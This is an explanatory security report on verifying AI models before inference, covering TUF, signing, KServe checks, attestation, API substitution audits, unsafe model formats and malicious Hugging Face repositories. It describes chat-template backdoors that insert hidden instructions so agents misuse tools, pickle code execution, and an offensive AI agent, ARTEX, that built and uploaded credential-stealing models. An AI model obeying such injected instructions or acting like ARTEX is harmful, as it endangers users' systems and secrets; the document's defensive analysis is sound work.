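The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. Work on it began in 2009, after researchers found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. TUF treats the files it protects as plain bytes, so a publisher can use it for models.

TUF divides the authority to sign among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | Main purpose |
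|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use, and how many of them must sign | Replacing stolen keys |
| Targets | The path, size and digest of each file | Detecting altered files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Preventing mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The version number of the current snapshot, and optionally its digest | Revealing freeze attacks |

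Every signed document has a version number and an expiry date. An automated process signs a new timestamp often, for example once a day, so the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine. The publisher should keep the other three roles' keys offline.

Suppose a host last saw timestamp 40, snapshot 12 and targets list 7. To check for an update, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for newer root documents, to learn whether any keys have changed.
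2. It downloads the timestamp, checks the signature, and rejects it if its version number is below 40 or its expiry date has passed.
3. It downloads the snapshot that the timestamp specifies and checks its signature, version number and expiry date. It also rejects a snapshot that gives a targets list older than number 7.
4. It downloads the targets list specified in the snapshot and checks it in the same way.
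5. It downloads the model files and compares their digests with the list.

If an attacker sends targets list 6, the host rejects it because it has already recorded number 7. The host also rejects list 7 combined with an older list from another part of the repository, because the snapshot gives the current number of each. An attacker can successfully resend yesterday's documents only until yesterday's timestamp expires. The host can then detect that it isn't getting current information, but it can't distinguish an attack from a network fault.

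TUF's protection against rollback requires the host to save the latest documents on permanent storage. This is a weakness for inference hosts, because a new pod in Kubernetes often starts with an empty disk. A pod without saved documents will accept an outdated set as long as it hasn't expired. If the timestamp lasts one day, an attacker can send the pod information up to a day old. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the latest documents outside the pod. The host also needs an accurate clock, because an attacker who sets it back can make expired documents look valid.

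An attacker who steals only the timestamp key can't introduce a harmful model, because the targets role has to sign the file list. The attacker can extend a freeze by signing new timestamps for the current snapshot, but only until that snapshot expires.

To replace a stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root document that omits it. The new document needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old rules and the new ones. If the old document required two root keys and the new one requires three, the change needs signatures from at least two keys listed in the old document and three listed in the new one. A host that has been off for a year can follow the changes one by one to the current keys. If a thief gets enough root keys to meet the requirement, this procedure no longer helps, and the publisher has to send every host a new root document by another route.

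TUF also can't authenticate the first root document, so each host has to start with a genuine one. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, though the host will detect this.

If the automated process that issues the regular timestamps breaks down, the timestamps expire and hosts refuse updates even though nobody has attacked them. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the design and says they address a fairly narrow threat. They may be too much work for a company with one host that downloads directly from the publisher. They are easier to justify when hundreds of hosts depend on a mirror, because a mirror can serve outdated files through a fault as well as an attack.

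### When a publisher withdraws a pinned version

A host pinned to one version gets no warning when the publisher withdraws that version because of a dangerous flaw. A freshness check could provide the warning, but it would also make the host prefer the latest version, which the operator may not have tested.

The operator can resolve this by keeping the pin and separately checking whether the publisher still approves the pinned version. Under TUF, the host downloads the current targets list and looks for the pinned files. If the publisher has removed them, the host reports a problem but doesn't install anything else. The operator can then test the replacement before moving the pin. The list can also include extra information about each file, so a publisher could explain a withdrawal there.

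This works only if the publisher maintains such a list and removes bad versions from it. An operator whose publishers don't do this can run an internal TUF repository that lists the models its staff have approved. When staff learn of a flaw in a model, they remove it from the list. Suppose the hosts check every ten minutes and each timestamp lasts two hours. A removal normally reaches every host within ten minutes. If an attacker blocks the new list, the hosts detect this in a little over two hours at most.

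The operator still has to decide what a host should do when it can't get a current list, because TUF leaves this choice to the software that uses it. If the host stops, anyone who can block the list can shut down the service, but if it carries on, an attacker can keep a withdrawn model in use. For most services, a reasonable compromise is to let running hosts continue, alert the staff at once and limit how long they may run without a current list.

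Unlike withdrawing one model, revoking a publisher's long-used key may lead hosts to reject every model signed with it, including good ones, unless they have reliable evidence of when the publisher made each signature. With keyless signing, each signature has its own temporary key, so there is no long-term key to revoke. If someone takes over the signer's account, operators can use the times in the log to reject signatures made after the takeover and keep the earlier ones.

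### Stolen keys, unknown signers and unchecked signatures

A thief with a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. CoSAI acknowledges this risk and gives the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, as an example. But the SolarWinds attackers inserted malicious code before the company signed its software, so the company itself put a valid signature on a harmful file, and protecting the key would not have prevented this.

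Keyless signing reduces the danger of a stolen key but makes the login account more valuable to attackers. An intruder who takes over an automated workflow can use it to sign a harmful model under the workflow's usual identity. Publishers can make this harder by requiring signatures from several people, as TUF allows, so that one stolen account isn't enough. This works well against theft by outsiders but less well against harmful changes made before signing, since all the signers may approve the same altered file.

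Another objection is that most users don't know whose signature to expect. Open-OSS, the account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, could have signed its malware and passed any check for a valid signature by Open-OSS. CoSAI replies that users should decide which identities they trust before they look at a signature, and stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. This is practical for a company that uses models from five publishers and can confirm each identity on the publisher's website, but much less so for someone who tries a new model from an unfamiliar account every week.

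The most serious objection to signatures is that few people use them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that developers have not widely adopted signed commits, although those who work on security software sign more than others. Simpler tools may not be enough to change this. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five signing systems that rely on login identities, concludes that this approach shifts usability problems without solving them.

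Supporters reply that people shouldn't have to check signatures by hand. A hub can verify each model at upload, and a company can verify it once at its internal mirror, before any host receives the files. CoSAI concedes that the hub's check adds limited value for users, who should verify the model anyway. A check at the mirror is more useful because one team can set it up for every host, though the hosts then have to trust the mirror.

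If nobody has signed a model, an operator can still pin the digests of a tested copy and sign the list of digests with the company's own key. The company's hosts can then use that signature to check that its staff approved the files.

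## Where the check is made, and what can change after it

A signed list of digests protects a host only if some program compares the list with the files the host is about to load. On a Kubernetes cluster, several programs could make this comparison. Some run before the download, when they have only the model's address, and others run after it, when someone may already have changed the files.

### What an admission controller can check

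An admission controller is a Kubernetes component that examines each new pod's description and can accept, reject or edit it before the pod starts. Two admission controllers, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, check signatures on the container images that the description names. Kliukovkin notes that both still need custom configuration to find a model mounted as an image volume.

For a model in an object store or on a hub, the description contains only an address. An admission controller could check the files at that address, but someone could replace them before the pod downloads them. Only the program that downloads the files can reliably check the ones that arrive. Kliukovkin therefore recommends checking at admission when the description identifies the exact bytes, and otherwise during the download.

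An admission controller can also arrange for another program to make the check. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model-validation operator, which does this. When someone creates a pod with a certain label, the operator adds a container that runs before the model server and verifies the signature on the files in the pod's volume. If the verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

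A pod without the label starts unchecked, and adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes creates the pod again. Whoever writes the pod's description can therefore skip the check by leaving out one line, unless a separate policy requires the label. The tool, which Sigstore describes as alpha software, supports only one set of verification rules per namespace, a section of a cluster that often belongs to one team. Kliukovkin points out that it also can't compare a model with a pinned digest.

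### KServe's proposed check during the download

Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's storage initializer, the container that downloads the model, also verify it. The proposal, RFC 5789, was still under review in July 2026. Nothing published since then appears to show that KServe has adopted it, so operators can't assume that their clusters verify models this way.

The design treats the storage server and the network as untrusted. It trusts the cluster's control software, the node, the container runtime and every other container in the pod. It also has to trust the description of the model service, because an attacker who could edit it could remove the check or choose another model.

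Operators could require a digest, a signature or both. The expected digest would cover a list of all the files' digests, so it would rule out older versions as well as altered files. Kliukovkin concedes that digest pinning doesn't yet work well with Hugging Face branches, whose files can change.

A signature policy specifies whose signature to accept and where to find it. It also specifies the model's name and, where available, its version, because checking only the signer's identity would let through the publisher's older releases and other models. Kliukovkin does not specify how a host should detect that a version is out of date.

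KServe can already decrypt a model inside trusted hardware, which protects the weights from being copied but doesn't establish who approved them. Another open question is whether the publisher of an encrypted model should sign the encrypted files or the decrypted ones. Signing the encrypted files would let a mirror check the model without the decryption key, while signing the decrypted files would cover what the server loads.

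### What happens when a check fails

The proposal has two modes. In enforce mode, the storage initializer stops with an error if the model fails the check, and the pod never starts serving. In warn mode, the pod starts anyway and KServe reports the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric.

Enforce mode also fails closed, meaning the pod doesn't start if the check can't finish. A missing signature, an unreachable verification service and a crash in the verification program all count as failures. If a missing signature didn't count as a failure, an attacker who controlled the storage could alter the model and delete its signature, and the host would accept the altered files.

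Warn mode gives no protection against an attacker, because an altered model still answers requests. Kliukovkin intends it only as a temporary step for companies with many existing models. A company could use it to find unsigned models, fix them and then switch to enforce mode one namespace at a time. Only a cluster administrator could change a namespace's setting, so a team couldn't turn off enforcement for itself.

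Failing closed lets an attacker who controls the storage stop new pods from starting by damaging one byte or deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts this denial of service as the right trade-off. The drawback is limited, because the same attacker could stop new pods under any policy by deleting the weights. Pods already running would continue, so the problem would appear when traffic growth or a machine failure required new ones.

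Kliukovkin says that keyless verification requires access to Sigstore's public infrastructure, so an outage there could stop new pods from starting even if nobody had attacked the model. Clusters without internet access would use a fixed key or certificate instead, which also avoids this dependence.

### Hashing 140 GB during and after the download

The storage initializer can hash the bytes as they arrive, or it can download the files first and then read them again to hash them. Kliukovkin timed both methods with SHA-256 on the single rented machine used for the delivery measurements. The table gives median times in seconds.

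| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 | 2,220.4 |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 | 2,219.8 |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 | 3,406.8 |

For the 140 GB model, hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, while hashing in a second pass added 1,186 seconds, or 53.4%. Reading the disk at its maximum speed accounts for 1,068 of those seconds. The 14 GB model fitted in the machine's 32 GB of memory, so the second pass didn't have to wait for the disk and took only 13 seconds.

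Those 13 seconds imply a hashing speed of about 1 GB/s, roughly eight times as fast as the disk. Hashing added little to the total time in this experiment because the disk was so slow. A 10 Gbit/s connection to a fast disk delivers 1.25 GB/s, which is slightly faster than one processor core could hash the data. The storage initializer could still keep up by hashing several shards at once on different cores.

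A client that writes the pieces of a file out of order can't hash them this way with SHA-256, so it needs a hash tree or a second pass over the file. Verifying a signature adds work that doesn't grow with the size of the model, though Kliukovkin hasn't measured it.

### The time-of-check gap

The time-of-check gap is the interval between checking an artefact and using it, during which someone can change it. Hashing during the download makes this gap longer than hashing afterwards. In the 140 GB test, the download took 37 minutes, so the first bytes to arrive had been on disk for over half an hour before the model server could read them. Hashing the files in a second pass after the download takes more time, but it checks them closer to their use. It can also detect a disk error from when the storage initializer was writing them.

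The storage initializer writes the model to a volume that other containers in the pod may also be able to use. A malicious container, or a person with permission to run commands in the pod, could alter a verified shard before the server loads it. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access, so a flawed server can't change the files, but containers with write access still can.

The danger is greater when several pods share a persistent volume, which is one of the options for Sigstore's operator. Suppose the operator verifies a model at 10:00, a training job overwrites a shard at 10:02 and the server reads it at 10:03. The server loads the altered shard even though the check worked correctly. Giving only one trusted process write access to the volume prevents this. Kliukovkin also mentions a trial version of the operator that keeps checking the files while the pod runs, which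 shortens the time a change can go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it.

Suppose a pod verifies its model on Monday, and an intruder alters a shard on the pod's volume on Wednesday. The server already has the weights in memory, so its answers don't change. On Friday the server crashes, and Kubernetes restarts only that container. Kubernetes doesn't rerun the storage initializer in this case, so the server loads the altered shard without a check.

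OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time a host uses a model. In this example, the server itself would have to check them when it starts. At 1 GB/s per core, hashing 140 GB takes about 140 seconds on one core, or about 18 seconds on eight if the disk can read the data fast enough. That delay is acceptable for most restarts, but on the slow disk in the experiment, hashing would take about 18 minutes.

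KServe can keep models on a node's local disk so that new pods start faster. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) gives an example configuration that identifies a cached model by its Hugging Face address, without a commit or digest. If the publisher updates the model after one node downloads it and before another does, the two nodes will have different files under the same address.

It is a security problem if a host records verification results by address, because a check of Monday's files would then apply to whatever the address returned on Thursday. Kliukovkin proposes recording results by the digest of the content instead, so that new files need a new check. Someone could still alter the cached files after the check, so the host has to protect them from changes or hash them again.

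According to KServe, pods on the same GPU node share storage for cached models, so a single altered shard could reach every copy of the model on that node. Version 0.18 added caches that belong to one namespace, which limits the damage to one team's services.

**Weights in memory.** After the server has loaded a model, checking the files can't detect changes to the weights in memory. A node administrator, or an attacker who has taken over the serving process, could overwrite those weights. The change would disappear when the server restarted, and an investigator would find files that still matched the signed list.

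The server could hash the weights in memory, but the result often wouldn't match any published digest, since serving programs may split weights between several GPUs or convert them to another number format. An operator could instead compute a digest right after loading and compare later digests with it, but an attacker who controlled the serving process could make it report the original digest. A reliable check requires hardware that separates the serving program from the rest of the machine.

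### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the system. It can be a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, so software outside the virtual machine can't read or alter the model.

In remote attestation, this hardware gives a distant user signed evidence of which software it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes the method for AI-assisted reviews of grant applications, describes a process with four steps:

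1. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a digest of its initial code and configuration, called the measurement.
2. The user sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce. The manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
4. The user checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

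The nonce prevents the provider from sending an old report recorded before someone changed the software.

Large models run on GPUs, which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current design that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after both reports pass. The hardware protects the weights in processor and GPU memory, and encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs and those among the GPUs.

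The processor's and GPU's reports may not identify the model. The processor's measurement covers the software at launch, but the weights usually arrive later. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the report from NVIDIA's previous generation of GPUs establishes that the chip is genuine and running in its protected mode. A server could pass both checks and then load any weights its software accepts.

There are two straightforward ways to include the weights. The developer can put the model's expected digest into the serving software and make the software refuse any weights that don't match. The measurement then covers the digest along with the code. Or the software can hash whatever weights it loads and add the result to the signed report, so the user can compare it with the publisher's digest. The second method lets one program serve many models.

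In both cases, the software should copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and load the model from it. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again to load the model, someone could change the file between the two reads. When the steps are done in this order, attestation protects against changes made to shared volumes and caches after the check, and prevents software outside the protected machine from changing the weights in memory.

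Protection appears to slow inference only modestly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements in which protected inference was less than 7% slower for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost as fast as usual for one with 70 billion. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on this kind of hardware.

### What attestation still requires users to trust

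Users have to trust the companies that make the processor and the GPU, since anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing keys could produce false reports. Users also need a current list of approved measurements. If the list still includes an old version with a known flaw, a server running that version will pass the check.

A measurement is only a digest, so someone also has to examine the software that was measured. To confirm that the source code matches that software, an auditor can build the program from source and check that it gives the same measurement. An attacker could use a flaw in the approved program to alter the weights from inside the protected machine without changing the measurement taken at launch. A program that loads adapters on request can also change the model's behaviour after it has reported the base model's digest.

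The sources disagree about whether trusted execution environments protect against attackers who can physically reach the machine. *OTRO* says they do, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says their design doesn't make them secure against such attackers and that users must assess the machine's surroundings separately. The latter view is safer to plan with, because attestation is often meant to protect users from the company running the server, and that company usually has the machine in its own building.

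### Testing which model an API serves

Most people who use a model through an API receive only text, so they can't hash the weights. They can use attestation only if the provider offers it. A provider, or an intermediary that resells access to other companies' models, could save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy.

Users can still compare the API's answers with those of a known copy of the model. Individual answers can differ even when the model is the same, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is therefore a statistical test of whether answers collected from both come from the same distribution.

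*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested this method and several others against providers who try to avoid detection. An auditor can ask the model for its name, run a benchmark, or compare the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. A provider can get around these checks by instructing a substitute model to give the expected name, recognising benchmark questions and sending them to the real model, or withholding the probabilities. It can also mix answers from both models to make the substitution harder to detect.

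Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the model behind an API with an authentic copy that the auditor runs locally. In a rank test, the auditor could give a prompt to the local copy 99 times and to the API once, then rank all 100 answers by a numerical score. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If the API's answers to many prompts repeatedly rank near one end, the models probably differ.

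Zhu and colleagues designed the test to avoid patterns that a provider could recognise. They report that it detected quantised models, harmful fine-tuning and complete substitution more reliably than earlier methods with the same number of requests. The test requires the authentic weights and hardware to run them, so customers can't use it on a closed model.

*KBF* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing a reseller with the developer's official API. The auditor prepares questions near the limits of the model's knowledge and keeps those the official API answers consistently. Where useful, the auditor prefers questions that a cheaper model answers differently. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

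Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the true rate were 17%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The method also relies on the official API serving the right model, so it can't detect a substitution by the developer.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect than complete substitution. Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 10 answers "7" 40% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 20% of the time. In 100 requests, the auditor would expect 40 sevens from the real model, give or take about 5, and 20 from the substitute, a difference that is easy to detect. If the provider sends only a tenth of requests to the substitute, the auditor would expect 38 sevens, which is well within the normal variation. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests to detect partial substitution as clearly as complete substitution.

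*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random numbers and strings in this way. Its method, IRIS, needs only the returned text. It estimates which model is answering and what share of requests goes to a substitute, and it decides during the audit how many requests to send. With the same budget, this adaptive approach raised the share of audits that hit their target from 73% to 87%. However, a provider may find it easy to recognise repeated requests for random numbers, and could then send them all to the real model.

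A failed test doesn't prove that the provider cheated. *KBF* notes that prompts, sampling settings and serving software can also change a model's answers. A different chat template could have the same effect. An auditor should match these settings as closely as possible and ask the provider about any remaining difference.

A passed test means only that the auditor found no difference in the answers collected. The weights could still differ, and the test would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the questions. The provider can also change the model after the audit. Customers are more likely to catch such a change if they repeat the test at irregular times and mix its questions with their ordinary requests.

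## Model files that run code when loaded

Some model files contain instructions that the loading library carries out. Loading such a file can give an attacker control of the host, even if the model has the expected digest, a valid signature and the current version number. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter relied on people running a script, but with a file of this kind, loading the model is enough.

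Digregorio and colleagues distinguish data-based formats from code-based ones. A data-based format stores a description of the model, and the library's own code builds the model from it. A code-based format stores a procedure for rebuilding the model, which the library runs. The best-known code-based format is Python's pickle.

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle can save almost any Python object to a file. The file contains a list of simple operations, and the loading program carries them out in order. It keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values in which each new value goes on top. For the fraction 3/4, the operations are essentially these:

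| Operation in the file | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Look up the name "Fraction" in Python's "fractions" module | Fraction |
| Add 3 | Fraction, 3 |
| Add 4 | Fraction, 3, 4 |
| Combine the top two values into a pair | Fraction, (3, 4) |
| Call the function with the pair as its input | 3/4 |
| Stop and return the top value | (empty) |

The lookup and the call are dangerous together because the file can name any function in any module on the host, including functions in Python's standard modules that delete files or start other programs. An attacker can write a file that names one of those instead of "Fraction" and supplies its input. The host runs the function while rebuilding the object, before anyone has used the model. The remaining operations can still produce a working model, so the operator may notice nothing.

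Pickle is meant to work this way, and Python's developers warn users not to load pickle files they don't trust. The format matters for inference hosts because PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building and running models, normally saves its files as compressed archives with a pickle inside.

PyTorch also has a restricted loader, which the operator selects by setting "weights_only=True". It rebuilds only tensors and simple values such as numbers, and does not import other modules listed in the file. The lookup in the table above would fail unless "Fraction" were on PyTorch's list of permitted names.

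In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, CVE-2025-32434, that let a specially made file run code even with the restriction on. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw, which affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and made the restricted loader the default. An operator who turned on the restriction in 2024 and never upgraded PyTorch is still vulnerable.

### Safetensors and GGUF

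A safetensors file contains only tensors and a description of them. It begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number format, shape, and start and end positions. The weights follow the header.

Suppose a model has two tensors of 16-bit numbers, a 2 × 3 table and a list of four. The table takes 12 bytes, from position 0 to 12, and the list takes 8 bytes, from position 12 to 20. The loader copies these ranges into memory. The loader has no operation for looking up or calling a function, so nothing in the file can make it call one.

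The weights in this example must take up exactly 20 bytes. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that the safetensors loader rejects a file if the tensors listed in its header don't exactly fill the rest of the file. An attacker therefore can't append a program to the end.

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. Desktop programs such as LM Studio and Ollama also use it. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*, it holds roughly the same contents as a safetensors repository, in one file instead of "a pile of necessary JSON files".

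| | safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Order of contents | Header length, header, weights | Header, metadata, list of tensors, padding, weights |
| Chat template | In a separate file | In the metadata |
| Bytes after the last tensor | The loader rejects the file | llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore them |
| Effect of editing the template | Changes the digest of a small text file | Changes the digest of the whole model file |

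A model still loads and answers questions normally when its GGUF file has an 11 MB program after the last tensor. llama.cpp never reads the program, so it does nothing there, but another program on the host could extract and run it. One advantage of GGUF over safetensors is that an operator who pins only the largest file's digest also detects a changed template.

The software that reads a data format can still have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) lists one in the function that older versions of llama.cpp use to read GGUF files. It is a "reachable assertion", meaning that an attacker can trigger an internal check that stops the program. A crash is much less serious than running an attacker's code. The entry rates the bug's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but it bases this score on leaked data rather than interrupted service, which fits the description poorly. Other bugs in programs like llama.cpp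 can be worse, because C++ lets a faulty program write outside its own data, and attackers can sometimes use that to run code.

### Safe modes that weren't safe

Digregorio and colleagues examined how five widely used frameworks save and load models: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They list 13 combinations of format and settings, six of which allow a model to run arbitrary code by design.

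Five of the six formats can involve pickle. The other, TensorFlow's SavedModel, is a data-based format that describes the model as a graph of operations. The paper cites earlier work showing that attackers can use TensorFlow's own operations to reach files and the network, so a graph that includes such operations can do as much harm as code. ONNX, another graph format, limits this risk by allowing only a fixed set of machine-learning operations.

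Keras describes a model's layers in a configuration file written in JSON, a text format for structured data. One type of layer, called Lambda, can contain Python code. Keras has a "safe mode", on by default, that prevents such layers in an untrusted model from loading.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes CVE-2025-1550, a flaw from early 2025 that let attackers bypass Keras's safe mode. The attack exploited how Keras finds and builds the components named in the configuration, and it needed no stored code. Pickle has the same weakness, because its loader also turns a name supplied by the file into a function call.

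Digregorio and colleagues (2025) searched by hand for flaws in the security features of frameworks that share complete models. They found six previously unreported flaws, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code, and concluded that no file format can guarantee safe loading. That conclusion is fair for formats that let a framework rebuild a whole model from a file, but too pessimistic for weights stored as safetensors, because a safetensors file specifies no layers or functions for a loader to build. The remaining risk comes from bugs in the loader and from the other files the model needs.

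The study also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that terms such as "safe mode" strongly influenced how secure they felt. Respondents tended to trust settings in which the researchers had found weaknesses. The Keras documentation warns that turning safe mode off can let a model run arbitrary code, so a reader may reasonably but wrongly infer that leaving it on prevents this.

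Some tools ask the user to decide whether a model file is safe to load. Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, lists any types in the file that aren't already trusted and refuses to load the file until the user approves them. Its protection depends on whether the user can recognise a dangerous type.

The five hubs in the study offer different degrees of protection. Hugging Face scans every upload. Kaggle doesn't publicly document any scanning of users' models and relies mainly on the isolation of its own cloud notebooks, which doesn't protect a host that downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. PyTorch Hub, which doesn't store models, fetches a Python script from a GitHub repository and uses it to build the model, so every use runs the publisher's code.

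### Code that comes with the repository

Some repositories include Python files because the model has an unusual architecture that the loading library has no code for. The "auto_map" entry in config.json refers to these files, and the transformers library runs them only if the operator sets "trust_remote_code" to true.

Once the operator has set this option, the publisher's code runs with all the permissions of the serving process, so it can read the same files and secrets and use the same network connections. Storing the weights in a safe format does not protect against this.

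The supposed Llama model mentioned at the start belonged to a small campaign that JFrog reported in November 2026. ThreatRoundup gives this account of JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published the model as llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The files gave an attacker three ways to run code:

- "auto_map" pointed to Python files that stole credentials.
- Two pickle files contained the same program.
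- The chat template contained code meant to escape from the program that fills in the template.

PyTorch 2.6 and later blocks the pickle files by default, and transformers blocks the template by processing it in a restricted environment. Neither protects an operator who has allowed the repository's Python files to run. Some inference servers process templates without these restrictions, so the template could still run its code there.

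JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, is an offensive hacking system that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and sent the machine's secrets to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog learned so much about the agent because these secrets included its API key, a database password and its list of tasks. Nobody has identified who was directing the agent.

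The agent then published nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader behaved. Five hours after the first model, the same account, under another name, published mistral-7b-utterance. It contained no weights, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickle files had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The code searched for model folders, the Hugging Face cache and the settings of several databases, so the agent was probably targeting a particular serving platform.

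Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found nothing in the two places where stolen data would have arrived, and it knows of no real victims. The campaign is therefore better evidence of how easily someone can try this attack than of how much damage it does.

The program sent its data to Hugging Face through the same interface that people use to upload files. A firewall that lets a host contact only Hugging Face would have let the data through. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing downloads from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it. This requires a proxy that can read the encrypted requests, since uploads and downloads go to the same server. A host that gets its models from an internal mirror can more simply block Hugging Face completely.

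An operator who needs custom code should read it before allowing it and then pin the commit. Without a pin, the permission also covers whatever code the publisher adds later.

The library also has to enforce the setting correctly. In 2026 Zafran, a security company, reported flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. Diffusers used one request to check whether the operator had to approve custom code and a separate request to load the code. If the repository contained no custom code during the check and an attacker added some before the second request, Diffusers would load it without the operator's approval. Pinning a commit should prevent this particular attack.

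Configuration files can also cause trouble outside model loading, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Chat templates as programs

Developers write most chat templates in Jinja, a small programming language for filling in text. A template can contain conditions and loops, and the serving program runs it before every reply. An attacker can write a template that escapes from Jinja and runs commands on the host, or one that changes the text the model receives.

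Escapes have been a known problem since at least May 2024, when Hugging Face published an analysis of template exploits in GGUF files (listed by Ecosyste.ms). The remedy is to run templates where they can't reach the rest of Python, as transformers now does. According to Düzgün, serving programs written in C++ use a limited version of Jinja that doesn't run on Python, so the usual escapes don't work in them.

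A template can insert hidden instructions without a sandbox escape, because templates are meant to produce text. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes this attack on GGUF files. Filters that examine the user's messages can miss the instructions, because the template adds them afterwards.

Pillar Security also warns that an attacker can arrange a repository so that the hub displays a clean template while users download a different one. Operators should read the template in the downloaded file rather than the one on the web page.

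Researchers later tested the attack on 18 models and four serving programs. Their templates could stay inactive until a chosen phrase appeared and could make an AI agent misuse its tools. This kind of backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights because anyone can read the template.

Reading the templates is manageable. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 quantised models, about 88% of them in GGUF, according to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*. Only around 2,600 had distinct templates. Most operators use a handful of models and can compare each template with the original developer's. They need to read the templates only if the two differ.

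An operator can also use a template's control over the conversation to make a model safer. Pillar Security tested a template that removed false role markers from users' messages and clearly separated those messages from trusted instructions. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised seven models' refusal rates for harmful requests by an average of 12.5%.

### Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million

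On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts.

| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | What has to happen before harmful code runs |
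|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user copies a command from the model's reply and runs it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | The user's message contains "What is", and an AI agent with access to PowerShell obeys the template |

PowerShell is a program for entering commands on Windows. Neither attack does anything when the model merely loads, unlike a malicious pickle file.

According to ThreatRoundup, the Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release. The other two held working "uncensored" models, which are altered to refuse fewer requests. These models had a Windows program after the last tensor, but their templates were still clean.

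On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones contained an instruction for the model to start every reply with a line of PowerShell. Pasting that line into PowerShell would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The program, called ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

The delay made the attack harder to notice. Someone who downloaded a model on 25 November and read its template would have found nothing wrong. Pinning that version would have kept the template clean but left the hidden program on their disk. To find the program, they would have had to compare the file's length with the end of its last tensor.

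When a message included the trigger phrase, the template in the timdedid models inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program themselves, and nobody has recovered the program that the script would have installed.

Both attacks targeted Windows, so they were aimed more at people who run models on their own computers than at companies with data-centre servers. But an attacker could write a similar instruction for Linux, and a server that lets a model use tools would be a more valuable target.

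The evidence doesn't support the "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title. The five repositories had 2,428 recorded downloads, and Düzgün acknowledges that these may come from fewer people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received a template without the command. Others may never have pasted the command or may have used a different operating system. An attacker can also inflate download counts, as the imitation of Privacy Filter showed.

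黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the download count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models, which it had done by 29 November. That is 379 more than in Düzgün's earlier count. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers examining the files.

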